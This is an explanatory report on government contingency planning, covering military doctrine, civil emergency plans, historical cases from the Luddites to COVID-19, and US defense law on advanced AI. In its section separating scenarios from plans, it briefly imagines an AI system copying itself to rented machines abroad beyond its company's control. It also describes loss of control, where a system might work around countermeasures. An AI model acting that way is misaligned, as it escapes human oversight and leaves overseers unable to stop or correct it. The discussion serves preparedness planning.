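# How governments plan for large technological disruptions such as advanced AI

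## What is a contingency plan, and who makes them?

A contingency plan is a plan made in advance for an event that might happen. It sets out who would do what, with what resources and under what authority. Governments keep such plans for invasions, floods, epidemics, nuclear accidents and the deaths of heads of state, and their staffs write, rehearse and revise them even in years when none of these events happens.

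Advanced AI, meaning AI systems at least as capable as the strongest now available, is hard to plan for because it could disrupt security, the economy or politics quickly, and no planner has lived through such an event. It is also hard to find out whether military, security and emergency institutions have plans for it comparable to their plans for war, because most war plans are secret. Outsiders know the numbers and general purpose of a few American plans, such as OPLAN 5027 for war in Korea and OPLAN 5029 for a sudden collapse of the North Korean state, but not the full list. The absence of a published plan for an AI crisis is therefore weak evidence that the military has none. It is somewhat stronger evidence for civil agencies, which publish much more.

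### The planning cycle

The US military is more open about its planning method than about its plans. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Publications Planning Series* page describes Joint Publication 5-0, *Joint Planning*, as the keystone document for joint planning, meaning planning that involves more than one armed service. The page also describes doctrine as official advice that gives way to the commander's judgment. The current edition of *Joint Planning* dates from 1 July 2025. NATO's counterpart is *Allied Joint Doctrine for the Planning of Operations (AJP-5)* (2026), a guide for commanders and their staffs that Britain intends to republish with national additions.

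The Air Command and Staff College's *Joint Campaigning JC5520 Syllabus* (2026), a course outline for US officers, lists the four planning functions in the 2025 edition: strategic guidance analysis, concept development, plan development and plan evaluation. In practice, a plan goes through a few more stages.

Planning begins with the president and the secretary of defense (now also called the secretary of war), who set broad aims in public documents, currently the National Security Strategy of November 2025 and the National Defense Strategy of January 2026. In the secret Contingency Planning Guidance, the secretary tells commands which events they must prepare for. A staff can study whatever it likes, but it normally writes a formal plan because someone higher up has ordered one. The list of existing plans therefore reflects what leaders have worried about, and only loosely which events are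 most likely.

Planners then work out what the task involves and what they do not know. When they cannot continue without a fact they lack, they make an assumption, which in US doctrine is a supposition treated as true without proof. For example, the real plan for a North Korean collapse is secret, but any staff planning for one would have to assume something about whether Chinese troops would cross the border, whether South Korea would want American help, and who would hold the nuclear weapons. Planners try to keep assumptions few and realistic, and they must keep checking them because one false assumption can make a long plan useless. For the least certain assumptions, they may write a branch, an alternative version of the plan to use if the assumption proves false.

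The staff then drafts several courses of action, or alternative ways of doing the job. It checks whether each would achieve the aim, whether the forces and supplies for it exist, whether the likely losses are worth it, and whether it differs enough from the others to give the commander a real choice. Officers then wargame the courses of action, with some playing the opponent and responding move by move while others note where each one breaks down. After a comparison, the commander chooses one. Students at the Air Command and Staff College spend nine class days practicing this sequence for an invented crisis in the South China Sea, from reading the guidance to drafting a five-paragraph warning order. Later in the course, they simulate two days of an air operation they designed and brief a commander on what they would change.

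The chosen course of action becomes a written plan. US doctrine has long graded plans by four levels of detail:

- Level 1 is a commander's estimate, which is little more than a set of options with a recommendation.
- Level 2 is a base plan, which describes the general concept, the main forces and the timing.
- Level 3 is a concept plan, or CONPLAN. It is a shortened plan with only some of the annexes, and a staff would usually have to expand it before anyone could carry it out.
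- Level 4 is an operation plan, or OPLAN. It has a full set of annexes on matters such as intelligence and logistics, and a deployment list that shows which units must arrive where, and in what order.

The practical advantage of an operation plan over a concept plan is mostly the time it saves in a crisis. In writing the deployment list, planners learn, for example, that a certain port cannot unload tanks fast enough, which they might otherwise discover only in the week of the crisis. But an operation plan occupies a great many people and goes out of date, so it makes sense to reserve that level of detail for the contingencies that leaders consider most dangerous or that would leave the least time to think. Neither kind of plan takes effect until the president decides to act and the secretary orders the forces to move.

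Between crises, staffs test their plans in exercises. The cheapest is a tabletop exercise, in which participants play decision-makers discussing their response to a scenario. Larger exercises involve whole headquarters communicating over their real networks, and sometimes troops and ships. Staffs then revise the plans to reflect the exercise results and changes in the world. This work is called "plan evaluation" in the 2025 doctrine and "plan assessment" in the 2020 edition, which listed four possible outcomes: planners refine the plan, adapt it to new circumstances, terminate it or execute it. The US military has updated its Korean war plan regularly since at least the mid-1990s without ever executing it.

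### Why staffs plan for events they do not expect

In April 2011, junior officers in training wrote CONPLAN 8888, a plan for US Strategic Command, the headquarters in charge of American nuclear forces, to defeat a zombie uprising. The Hoover Institution's archive entry on the document, *CONPLAN 8888 (Counter-Zombie Dominance)* (2011), explains that the students had to learn the Pentagon's formal planning system of the time. Using a fictitious enemy made the lessons livelier, kept secret information out of the classroom and avoided offending real countries.

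The Star Tribune's *If Zombies attack, the Pentagon is ready* quotes the officers' explanation that they picked "a completely-impossible scenario" because the public might mistake an exercise about a fictional "Tunisia" or "Nigeria" for a real plan. When the document became public, a Strategic Command spokeswoman, Captain Pamela Kunze, confirmed that it was a training tool.

U.S. Strategic Command's *CONPLAN 8888-11 "Counter-Zombie Dominance"* (2011) follows a serious planning format, with sections on assumptions, phases, legal considerations, supporting plans, operational limitations and the conditions for putting the plan into effect. The students who wrote it even had to invent an order from above. The Escapist reported that its stated purpose was to "fulfill fictional Contingency Planning Guidance (CPG) tasking" for a Level 3 plan, or concept plan. Its three objectives were to maintain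 a defensive posture to protect uninfected people, eradicate the zombies, and help civil authorities keep law and order during and after the outbreak.

Much of this would carry over to a realistic emergency. A staff that has worked out when soldiers may lawfully help the police in a zombie outbreak has done some of the thinking for an epidemic. Planners value the practice as well as the document, because people who have divided up one strange problem among departments will probably divide up the next one faster. But CONPLAN 8888 came with no forces, money or legal authority, and it trained only the people who wrote it. It is good evidence that military staffs can apply their method to almost any problem, but it doesn't show that they have planned for any particular one.

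Real plans have sometimes covered events nearly as unexpected. Between the world wars, American planners kept War Plan Red for a war with the British Empire, including a variant, Crimson, for Canada. Outsiders can easily mistake such a plan for an intention. On 4 December 1941, three days before the attack on Pearl Harbor, the *Chicago Tribune* published Rainbow Five, a plan that involved sending five million American soldiers to fight Germany. Politicians who opposed entering the war accused President Roosevelt of breaking his word. Henry Stimson, the secretary of war, answered in effect that a War Department that failed to plan for every contingency would be neglecting its duty. I think most planners would agree with Stimson, but the row did real damage, and the zombie plan was designed to avoid the same kind of damage seventy years later. Officials have most to fear from a leak when the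 plan concerns a friendly country or their own citizens.

### Military staffs, emergency planners and foresight units

Military planning staffs have the advantage of writing for a commander who can give orders to most of the units in the plan. If the plan requires a transport squadron in a certain place on the fourth day, someone has the authority to send it there.

Civil emergency planners rarely command the organizations in their plans. They work in cabinet offices, interior ministries, health departments and town halls, and in the United States at the Federal Emergency Management Agency. The hospitals, water companies, police forces and charities in their plans have their own managers, so a civil emergency plan is closer to a set of agreements about who will do what. Emergency powers back up these agreements. They are legal authority that a government gains only after it declares an emergency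 or some other legal trigger occurs. For example, when an American governor asks for help after a hurricane, the president can declare a major disaster, which releases federal money and staff.

Civil planners often use a risk register to choose what to prepare for. A risk register is a government's list of dangers, usually ranked by likelihood and impact, and Britain publishes a version of its register. The method works best for acute risks, which are sudden events. An explosion at a chemical plant happens at a particular time and place, and planners can estimate how many burns beds it would require. Chronic risks, such as the spread of drug-resistant bacteria, build up slowly, so it is much less obvious when a plan for them should start. Some effects of AI, such as a gradual loss of jobs, look chronic, but others could be sudden.

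Foresight units are small teams, often close to the head of government, that study long-term change and write scenarios. Singapore has one, the Centre for Strategic Futures, in its Prime Minister's Office. In the United States, the National Intelligence Council long published a series called *Global Trends*, and the 2021 edition contained five scenarios for the world in 2040. In one of them, a global food crisis leads the European Union and China to head a movement for sweeping international reform. Foresight units have the most freedom to consider strange futures because nobody has to buy equipment or move troops based on what they write. For the same reason, ministers can read their work without acting on it.

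### Why a scenario or a strategy is not a plan

People and governments use the term "contingency plan" loosely, so it helps to follow one imaginary case through the different documents. Suppose an AI system copies itself from a company's computers to rented machines in several countries, and the company cannot stop it.

A scenario would be the story of how this happened, with details such as which company was involved, how long it took anyone to notice, and what the system did next. It describes a possible future that people use to test their plans, not a forecast. A scenario can be excellent without assigning any official a task.

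A strategy sets aims and priorities, such as keeping AI systems under human control, spending more on computer security and working with allies. These could all be sensible, but a duty officer would still have no instructions in an emergency. The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 is a strategy by this test, despite its title, because it is mostly a list of policy measures to promote and secure American AI.

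A contingency plan would name the official who decides that the emergency has begun and the evidence that official needs. It would identify who can order a data center to cut off the machines, under which law, and what happens if the owner refuses or the data center is abroad. It would also list who holds the telephone numbers and who pays. Finally, the officials who would carry out the plan would work through the scenario in an exercise to see whether they could use it. Exercises are worthwhile even without a plan, since participants discover what they lack, but they forget what they learned unless someone has the job of writing down the answers and keeping them current.

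### Accidents and attacks, rival states, and conflict at home

A technological disruption is a change in technology large and fast enough to upset security, the economy or politics. It can take the form of an accident or attack involving the technology, a rival state's sudden advantage, or domestic conflict over the technology. Different parts of government would handle each of these.

An accident or attack involving the technology is closest to what emergency planners already know. Criminals might use an AI system to shut down hospitals, or a faulty system might disrupt a payment network. The least familiar case is loss of control, in which an AI system acts outside human oversight and people cannot readily stop or correct it. Unlike a flood or fire, such a system might try to get around planners' countermeasures, so planning for it would in that respect resemble war planning.

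Defense and intelligence staffs plan for a rival state gaining a sudden advantage. The usual example is the Soviet launch of Sputnik, the first satellite, in 1957, which did no damage but within days changed what Americans believed about their own safety. With AI, the fear is often that another country will be first to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds human experts across a wide range of fields. Definitions differ, and OpenAI's charter refers to highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work, which is a test of economic output more than of expertise. The definition matters to planners because a plan can include conditions for implementation, as the zombie plan did. If the condition were "a rival achieves AGI", officials would have to agree, on incomplete intelligence, that it had happened.

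Domestic conflict over the technology is social or political struggle about its effects or control. It ranges from lawful protest, strikes and elections to sabotage, such as English textile workers' machine-breaking in the 1810s. Most of these activities are a normal part of democracy, and governments should not treat them as emergencies. Police forces and armies have plans for riots whatever the cause, but those plans do not resolve the underlying dispute.

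One kind of disruption could also cause another. If an AI system blacked out a city, crowds might turn on the companies that built it. If the government then closed its own data centers, it might worry that a rival was pulling ahead. Emergency managers, police and defense staffs would each have a plan for one of these problems, but each might have assumed that the others would not be happening at the same time.

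## Did plans for earlier upheavals work?

Governments have a mixed record of planning for upheavals. They have often prepared carefully for something similar to what then happened, but different in important ways. Five cases have left enough evidence to compare the plan with the event: the Luddite attacks on textile machinery, preparations for nuclear war, an American commission on automation, the Year 2000 computer problem and the COVID-19 pandemic. These cases probably make planning look somewhat worse than it is, because failures lead to inquiries and books, while successful plans may leave little record.

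### The Luddites, 1811 to 1813

In 1811, stocking-makers in Nottinghamshire began breaking the knitting frames of employers who used them to make cheap goods and push down wages. According to The National Archives' *Record revealed*, the attacks spread in 1812 to Yorkshire and Lancashire, where newer machines threatened other skilled trades. The Luddites also sent petitions, held public protests, and wrote to officials and factory owners.

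The British government had no plan for this. It had an army and a 1788 law against frame-breaking, but no professional police. The Home Office, the ministry responsible for public order, had only a small staff of clerks. Local magistrates, mostly landowners and clergymen, wrote to London asking for soldiers. By the summer of 1812 about 12,000 troops were in the disturbed counties, more than Wellington had taken to Portugal in 1808. The troops had trouble finding the raiders, who came at night and whose neighbors would not name them. The authorities turned to spies, and The Victorian Web quotes a complaint in Parliament that the spies had incited the crimes.

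Parliament's main response was the Frame Breaking Act, which made frame breaking punishable by death. It became law on 20 March 1812, a year after the first attacks. William Cartwright, who owned a mill at Rawfolds in Yorkshire, prepared better than the state. He expected an attack, so he barricaded the building and slept there with a few soldiers and workmen. In April 1812 they held off about 150 men, two of whom died.

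In January 1813 a special court at York sent seventeen men to the gallows, and Luddite attacks mostly stopped. Trade and harvests improved around the same time, so it is hard to say how much the repression contributed. But in June 1816 Luddites attacked Heathcoat and Boden's mill in Loughborough, in what the University of Nottingham describes as probably the largest single act of Luddism in the East Midlands, and seven more men were eventually hanged.

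Meanwhile, the original complaint went unresolved. The House of Commons passed a bill in 1812 to regulate the knitting trade, but the House of Lords rejected it. Nottingham magistrates tried and failed to broker an agreement between employers and knitters. A government with a plan might have made the same choices, since many ministers thought the state should not interfere in wages. But it would probably have needed less than a year to work out who should send troops where, and under what law.

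### Nuclear civil defense and "fantasy documents"

Civil defense, meaning wartime measures to protect the public, has involved a great deal of planning for a nuclear war that has not happened. The most ambitious American plan was crisis relocation, which officials worked on from the 1970s. If relations with the Soviet Union broke down over several days, about 150 million people would leave some 400 cities and other likely targets for small towns, whose residents would shelter and feed them.

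The evacuation plan required the president to recognize the danger days in advance and order people to leave without provoking the attack. The roads would have to handle the traffic, the host towns would need food for several times their normal population, and the Soviet Union would have to refrain from attacking during the move. The Postal Service prepared emergency change-of-address cards, but many towns and counties refused to take part, and the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) abandoned the plan in the mid-1980s. In Britain, ministers canceled a national civil defense exercise in 1982 after about twenty local councils declined to join it.

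The American sociologist Lee Clarke called such plans "fantasy documents" in *Mission Improbable* (1999). Clarke argues that organizations are under pressure to show they can handle a danger even when nobody has relevant experience of it, so they write plans that liken the unknown event to a familiar one. Planners, for example, compared evacuating cities before a nuclear war to a large hurricane evacuation or a bad rush hour. These documents serve mainly to persuade outsiders that the experts are in control, though many planners believe what they write. The public may then accept a danger it would otherwise have refused, and officials stop looking for better answers.

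Crisis relocation never faced a real test, but another of Clarke's examples did. The companies running the Alaska oil pipeline planned to get equipment to a tanker spill in about five hours. When the *Exxon Valdez* ran aground in March 1989, the equipment took around fourteen hours to arrive, partly because the barge meant to carry it was out of service.

Clarke's idea is easy to overuse. Any plan for an event without precedent rests on analogies, and it is hard to know in advance which of them are bad. Some civil defense advice was also sound. Radiation from fallout drops about tenfold for every sevenfold increase in the time since the explosion, so after two days it is at roughly a hundredth of its level at one hour. People outside the blast zones who stayed in a basement for a couple of weeks would have been much more likely to survive. The fantasy was the larger claim that relocation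 would allow most of the country to survive.

Local civil defense offices also helped with the tornadoes and floods that came every year. In *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, a paper for the American research institute RAND, Jackson (2026) names civil defense as one model for making a society resilient to AI accidents. The local offices seem more worth copying than the evacuation maps.

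### The American automation commission, 1964 to 1966

In the early 1960s many Americans expected computers and automatic machinery to put millions of people out of work. Unemployment was above 5 percent, and in March 1964 a group of academics and activists sent President Johnson a memorandum, *The Triple Revolution*, warning that automation would break the link between jobs and income. That August, Congress created the National Commission on Technology, Automation, and Economic Progress. Its members included union leader Walter Reuther, IBM head Thomas Watson Jr., and economist Robert Solow.

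The commission published its findings in February 1966 as *Technology and the American Economy*. It accepted that output per hour had grown about 3 percent a year since 1947, up from about 2 percent in the decades before. But it saw no sign that technical change over the next ten years would outrun the government's ability to keep people employed by maintaining demand for goods and services. It expected machines to destroy particular jobs and badly hurt some workers and regions, but it blamed high overall unemployment on too little spending.

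They proposed that the government act as employer of last resort, starting with 500,000 public service jobs. They also wanted a minimum family income, fourteen years of free public education, and a national computer service to match workers with vacancies.

The forecast held up well. The number of employed Americans rose from about 71 million in 1965 to about 86 million in 1975, and when unemployment jumped in the mid-1970s, economists mostly blamed a recession and high oil prices. The proposals had less success, because by the time the commission reported, tax cuts and spending on the Vietnam War had helped push unemployment below 4 percent and the government had lost interest. Parts of the program came back later, usually for other reasons. President Nixon's bill for a minimum family income passed the House in 1970 but died in the Senate. Congress funded public service jobs from 1971 and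 created a tax credit for low-paid workers in 1975.

The commission wrote a strategy, but a contingency plan might have lasted better. Its proposals had no automatic triggers, such as a level of unemployment at which hiring for public jobs would start, so they depended on Congress being worried in the month they arrived. By contrast, American unemployment insurance has paid out in every recession since the late 1930s without anyone having to decide again that people who lose their jobs need help.

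### The Year 2000 problem

Early programmers saved scarce computer memory by storing years as two digits, so that 1967 became 67. When 00 followed 99, a program that calculated ages or interest by subtracting one date from another could produce nonsense or stop. This threat was unusually easy to plan for because it had a date, engineers understood it down to the line of code, and each system's owner stood to suffer if it failed. The remedy was tedious and mostly the same everywhere: list every system, find the dates, rewrite or replace the program, test it with the clock set forward, and arrange a fallback in case it still failed.

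In February 1998, President Clinton put John Koskinen, a former budget official, in charge of coordinating American work on the Year 2000 computer problem. Federal agencies spent more than $8 billion. The Commerce Department put total American spending at about $100 billion, and worldwide estimates ranged from $300 billion to $600 billion. Officials also prepared in case the repairs failed. A $50 million center in Washington collected reports from around the world on the night of the date change, and Russian officers sat beside American ones in Colorado so that neither country would mistake a computer fault for a missile launch.

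The Y2K bug caused few computer failures. A faulty repair disrupted American spy satellite data for several days. A hospital computer in Sheffield, England, miscalculated the ages of pregnant women and gave more than 150 of them wrong results for Down syndrome screening before anyone noticed.

People have argued ever since about whether the effort was necessary. Skeptics point out that Italy, Russia and South Korea did much less and came through about as well, as did many schools and small firms that did nothing. The Australian economist John Quiggin argued that organizations could have fixed many systems cheaply after they failed, and that few people had an incentive to say so beforehand. Defenders reply that the countries that started late relied less on old mainframe software and received programs that suppliers had already repaired. They add that testing before the date uncovered faults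 that would have stopped payrolls and payments.

The defenders have the stronger case on banks, telephones and power, where one failure could have spread to many other organizations. The skeptics are probably right about much of the spending on office computers, where fixing a fault afterward would have cost little. The dispute itself may have done some damage. Afterward, a precaution that worked looks much like one that was never necessary, and voters rarely reward officials for a disaster that doesn't happen.

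### Britain's plan for influenza

Mengesha, Collins and colleagues (2026) point out in *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* that an influenza pandemic topped the UK risk register from 2008 to 2020. Yet British preparations did not allow for a virus that spreads through people without symptoms. In 2019 many people in Britain and abroad believed the country was among the best prepared in the world. Hallett (2024) concluded in *Module 1*, the first report of the public inquiry into the Covid-19 pandemic, that Britain had "prepared for the wrong pandemic".

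The error shows up most clearly in the worst cases that officials chose to plan for. Each edition of the government's confidential risk assessment contained two for infectious disease:

| Edition | Deaths assumed in an influenza pandemic | Deaths assumed from another new disease |
|---|---|---|
| 2014 | 750,000 | 200 |
| 2016 | 750,000 | 101 to 1,000 |
| 2019 | 820,000 | 200 |

Officials modeled the second kind of disease on the SARS outbreak of 2002 to 2003, which killed 774 people worldwide. They assumed that basic contact tracing, which means finding and isolating people a patient might have infected, would control such a disease. For influenza, they estimated deaths as if nobody tried to slow the virus. As a result, nobody prepared for a new disease that was as widespread as influenza but that contact tracing and isolation might slow. COVID-19 was such a disease, and official figures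 linked it to more than 225,000 British deaths by June 2023.

The plan was the UK Influenza Pandemic Preparedness Strategy of 2011, which later chapters of the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 1 report* examine in detail. Its planners assumed that half the population would fall ill and that up to 2.5 percent of the sick would die, or up to 837,500 people in a country of 67 million. They told local services to prepare to "cope with" 210,000 to 315,000 extra deaths over fifteen weeks, perhaps half of them within three weeks.

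The planners thought that stopping the virus was almost certainly impossible and that slowing it would have little effect. Under their plan, the government would encourage healthy people to carry on as normal and rely on voluntary compliance with its advice. They did not examine border screening, mass contact tracing or a stay-at-home order in detail, and the Treasury had no plan for the economic effects of such measures.

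When the virus arrived, ministers dropped the strategy. On 23 March 2020 they ordered people to stay at home. Mark Woolhouse, an epidemiologist at the University of Edinburgh, told the UK Covid-19 Inquiry that lockdown was "an ad hoc public health intervention contrived in real time". National output fell by a quarter between February and April.

Officials gave the inquiry some reasonable defenses. Experts throughout the Western world regarded influenza as the biggest threat, and it probably still is. Katharine Hammond, who ran the civil service unit for emergencies, said that planning for several kinds of pandemic would have taken more staff than the unit had. Christopher Whitty, the chief medical officer for England, only partly accepted that the doctrine was wrong, because he thought a country also needs a plan for what to do when everything else fails.

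Hallett answered that SARS and MERS, both coronaviruses, had made a coronavirus pandemic foreseeable. This seems right, but planners who had foreseen it might still have planned badly. Matt Hancock, the health secretary at the time, thought the bigger mistake was assuming that nobody could stop a pandemic, and a coronavirus plan built on the same assumption would have failed too.

Some of the preparation seems to have existed only in name. For eleven years, successive risk assessments referred to a national contingency plan for SARS. Hallett asked the government for the plan, never received it, and was not satisfied that it had ever existed. Officials could reassure one another by mentioning it, even if nobody had written it. The inquiry did receive two interim plans by public health agencies, one of them marked as an internal document.

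The 2011 strategy also went more than eight years without an update. In November 2019 officials noted that it needed a "refresh", meaning only minor changes, within six months.

### Crimson Contagion

The United States held its main pandemic exercise months before COVID-19 appeared. The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) ran Crimson Contagion from 13 to 16 August 2019, after several smaller events earlier that year. Participants came from 19 federal departments and agencies, 12 states, 74 local health departments and regional coalitions, 15 tribal nations and pueblos, and 87 hospitals. In the scenario, a new strain of bird influenza began in China and reached the United States through air travelers. It made 110 million Americans ill, put 7.7 million in the hospital and killed 586,000, according to the New York Times, as quoted by Political Wire (2020).

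The most useful results concerned administration. According to HHS's *Crimson Contagion 2019 Functional Exercise After-Action Report* (2020), the department was supposed to lead the federal response but had no way to assign tasks to other departments. An influenza pandemic did not count as a "major disaster" under the Stafford Act, the main American disaster law, so FEMA's disaster fund was probably unavailable. HHS would need more than $10 billion at once for vaccines and other supplies, and did not have it.

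American factories could not make enough vaccines, needles or N95 masks, and imports would not fill the gap. HHS and FEMA kept their information in separate systems and sent the White House separate briefings. States were unsure how to request supplies from the national stockpile, and they caused confusion by closing schools at different times.

Much of this actually happened the following spring. Hospitals ran short of masks, states bid against one another for supplies, and in March the White House handed the lead from HHS to FEMA. Congress finished passing the first $8.3 billion on 5 March, about two months after the first reports from Wuhan. One legal obstacle did not stop President Trump from declaring an emergency under the Stafford Act on 13 March and later approving major disaster declarations in every state. The participants had practiced for influenza, but they had identified most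 of the American government's weak points because their findings concerned money, authority and supplies, which are just as necessary in responding to a coronavirus.

Knowing this in advance changed little, for two reasons. HHS finished its account of the exercise in December 2019 and dated the report January 2020, which left almost no time to fix anything. The planning also took place "many layers down in the bureaucracy" and never got enough attention from Congress or the top of the administration, the New York Times reported in an article reprinted by Pulse Uganda as *Before virus outbreak, a cascade of warnings went unheeded*. British governments had more time and did no better. Hallett found that they had failed to learn enough from exercises going back many years.

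### Did countries with higher preparedness scores do better?

In October 2019 the Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American nonprofit, and the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security published the Global Health Security Index, which scores 195 countries from 0 to 100 in six categories: preventing outbreaks, detecting them, responding quickly, the health system, compliance with international norms, and wider risks such as political instability and poor infrastructure. The United States ranked first and Britain second, but within months both had some of the highest covid-19 death rates in the world.

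Early studies found little support for the index. Haider, Yavlinsky and colleagues (2020), in *The Global Health Security index and Joint External Evaluation score*, found only weak correlations of 0.31 and 0.37 between countries' deaths and their scores on the index and on a similar assessment by the World Health Organization (WHO). *Analyzing the GHSI puzzle of whether highly developed countries fared worse* (2022) opens by noting that the index had failed most of the published tests, some of which linked higher scores to more deaths.

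Timing explains some of this. Goldschmidt (2022), in *The Global Health Security Index*, found that among Britain and the larger European Union countries, those that scored better on the index had higher death rates early in the pandemic (a correlation of 0.52). The relationship had disappeared by the end of 2020, and by July 2021 better-scoring countries had lower death rates (−0.55).

Differences in counting are another part of the explanation. Rich countries with good laboratories test more people and record more of their COVID-19 deaths. *Pandemic preparedness improves national-level SARS-CoV-2 infection and mortality data completeness* (2024) confirmed that countries with higher preparedness scores had more complete figures. Rich countries also have older populations, and the virus mostly killed old people. A fair comparison has to correct for both age and the completeness of the data.

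Ledesma, Isaac and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluation of the Global Health Security Index as a predictor of COVID-19*, used estimates of excess deaths, meaning deaths above the normal number, for 183 countries in 2020 and 2021. They divided each country's excess deaths by the number it would have had if people of each age had died of COVID-19 at the American rate. A ratio of 1 means that a country had as many excess deaths as American death rates would predict. The average, weighted by population, was 1.79.

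Before the correction for age, countries with higher scores had slightly more deaths (a correlation of 0.11, which could be chance). After the correction, they had fewer (a correlation of −0.39). Adjusting for national income, each extra five points on the index went with a ratio 0.21 lower.

This result disappeared when Ledesma and colleagues switched to estimates of excess deaths from WHO or The Economist, which rely more on officially reported deaths. Their preferred estimates came from the Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation at the University of Washington, which uses a statistical model to fill in missing data. If the model's inputs include measures of health-system quality, the model itself could have produced some of the correlation. The main analysis also used the 2021 scores, which countries may have raised by responding to the pandemic, although the team ran a check with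 the 2019 edition. The GHS Index website lists the researchers' employers as Brown University, the Gates Foundation and the Nuclear Threat Initiative. The Nuclear Threat Initiative helped to create the index, which is a reason for caution but does not make the calculations wrong.

Bollyky, Hulland and colleagues (2022), in *Pandemic preparedness and COVID-19*, used estimates from the same institute for 177 countries and reached a different answer. They looked separately at infections per person and the share of infected people who died, adjusting each for factors that governments could not quickly change. None of the 12 preparedness indices they tested had a meaningful association with either outcome. Countries with more trust in government, more trust between people and less corruption had fewer infections. If the link were causal, raising trust in government everywhere to at least the Danish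 level might have cut infections by 13 percent, and doing the same for trust between people might have cut them by 40 percent. It is far from certain that the link is causal, and they could not explain most of the variation in infections.

The two results may be closer than they look. Among the separate measures that Ledesma and colleagues tested, government effectiveness had a correlation of −0.60 with the death ratio. For having a national plan for health emergencies, the correlation was −0.23, which did not pass the strict threshold they set because they were testing 57 measures. For exercising response plans it was −0.12, which may well be chance. On this evidence, a competent government helped much more than a written plan, although an index like this can record whether a plan exists much more easily than whether it is good.

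*Structural gradients in excess mortality during and after the COVID-19 pandemic* (Jang, Choi and colleagues, 2026) supports that reading. Across 59 countries, higher scores went with lower excess mortality in 2020 and 2021, but the link mostly lost statistical significance when the researchers analysed advanced and emerging economies separately. Rich countries had both higher scores (58 on average, against 47) and fewer excess deaths, so the index may largely have measured wealth and institutions. Only two of the six categories, early detection and the risk environment, had a significant link to mortality in 2021. The sample leans toward richer countries because the researchers needed complete monthly death records.

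New Zealand's PHCC, a public health research group, reports that the index strongly predicted lower excess deaths in countries that are not islands but was not a useful predictor for islands. Islands could seal their borders, an option that even prepared countries with land borders did not have. Among 36 islands, *Impact of Covid-19 control strategies on health and GDP growth outcomes* (2025) linked each additional day of the strictest border closure to lower excess mortality. Its model, which also included income, explained 58 percent of the variation.

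Comparisons within one country avoid some of these problems, since the laws and currency are the same. Boyce (2023), in *State-level public health preparedness indices as predictors of COVID-19 mortality outcomes*, compared two preparedness indices with deaths across the American states in three periods of 2020. Early on, better-prepared states reported more deaths. In the second period, higher scores on one index were associated with lower excess mortality, and Boyce found no other significant links. Preparedness scores probably carry some information, but a government could not use them to estimate how many lives a better plan would save.

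### When plans helped

Plans succeeded most clearly when planners knew what would go wrong and the people who had to fix it owned the systems at risk. The Year 2000 computer repairs met both conditions. An AI crisis might partly meet the second, since a company or data center operator could be the first to act, but planners probably wouldn't know in advance when it would happen.

For less predictable events, the most helpful preparations were those that people could adapt to a purpose they had not planned for. In 2015 a traveler carried MERS into South Korea and set off an outbreak in its hospitals. Afterward the government changed the law to let regulators approve new tests in an emergency. In late January 2020 health officials asked companies to make a COVID-19 test, and the regulator approved the first one about a week later. Researchers at the University of Oxford, who had been working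 on a MERS vaccine with British government money, adapted the same design to the new virus. Both groups were a little lucky to have prepared for a closely related virus, but they had not needed to predict the new one.

British officials drew a similar lesson. Christopher Wormald, the top civil servant in the health department, told the inquiry that "we were overreliant on plans, period", and that the department now thinks more about flexible capabilities that it can use in many kinds of emergency. But moving away from plans can go too far. A government with laboratories and tracing staff can still lose weeks if nobody has settled who may order them into action, which was the problem in Crimson Contagion.

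Exercises helped when the people who took part were the ones who later had to respond. In *How New Mexico Prepared for COVID-19*, a podcast from the American research organization CNA, two people who worked on the state's response describe how the lessons of Crimson Contagion shaped it. They are judging their own work, so this is modest evidence, but it fits what happened in Washington, where the findings had not reached anyone with the power to use them.

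Hallett wants the British governments to hold a national pandemic exercise at least every three years, publish the findings within three months, and publish an action plan within six. Red teams of outsiders would regularly challenge the planners' assumptions. If the US government had followed that timetable, its action plan for the Crimson Contagion exercise would have been due in February 2020. That would still have been too late, which is an argument for holding exercises regularly instead of waiting until a threat looks close.

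Money and legal authority are the slowest things to arrange in an emergency, so plans worked better when someone had settled both beforehand. HHS knew by the autumn of 2019 that it would need $10 billion on the first day and could not get it without a new vote in Congress. The automation commission's jobs program also needed a vote in Congress, which did not come soon after the commission's report.

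Plans that relied on the public needed its agreement. American towns refused to host evacuees under crisis relocation plans, and British councils refused even to rehearse. In the pandemic, countries where people trusted the government and one another seem to have had fewer infections, and governments cannot build that trust at short notice. The Luddites asked Parliament for help with wages before and during their attacks on machinery, but by the time ministers paid attention to Nottinghamshire, people there no longer expected anything from them.

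## What are militaries planning for advanced AI?

The clearest public evidence is in the US National Defense Authorization Act, the annual law that sets policy for the Department of Defense. Section 1535 of the act for fiscal 2026, which became law on 18 December 2025, required the secretary of defense to create an Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee. Congress ordered the department to study AI systems more capable than any that exist, but it did not order a contingency plan for them. The secretary could have ordered one separately in the secret Contingency Planning Guidance, and outsiders would probably not know.

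### The AI Futures Steering Committee

The idea came from Senator Mike Rounds, a South Dakota Republican, who proposed an "Artificial General Intelligence Steering Committee" with a deadline of 1 April 2026 in *S. 2604* (Rounds, 2025). Congress kept the deadline and kept AGI in the committee's duties, but removed it from the name.

The final text is in the AI law database AGORA, under *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535 ("Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee")* (2025). The deputy secretary of defense and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff lead the committee. Its members include the second-ranking officers of the Army, Navy, Marine Corps, Air Force and Space Force, the vice chief of the National Guard Bureau, the department's chief digital and AI officer, and the under secretaries for weapons buying, research, intelligence and the budget. The secretary of defense can add others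 from the department. Officials this senior could order a plan and fund it, but they have little time, so their staffs would presumably do most of the work.

Congress gave the committee six duties:

1. Write a policy for evaluating, adopting and governing AI systems more advanced than any existing ones, up to and including AGI, and for reducing their risks.
2. Forecast, over several time horizons, how AI models and the technologies behind them could lead to AGI.
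3. Assess how adversaries might develop and use AI, including any pursuit of AGI.
4. Analyze how putting advanced AI into the department's networks would affect future commanders.
5. Write a strategy for adopting and overseeing advanced AI, covering ethical and technical limits, ways for people to override the systems, resources, and measurable goals.
6. Analyze the threat from adversaries' use of advanced AI and develop options for defending against it.

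The committee must meet at least once every three months. The deputy secretary must report its findings to Congress by 31 January 2027 and publish the unclassified part, and the committee's mandate ends on 31 December 2027. The section does not define AGI, so the members will have to agree on a definition themselves.

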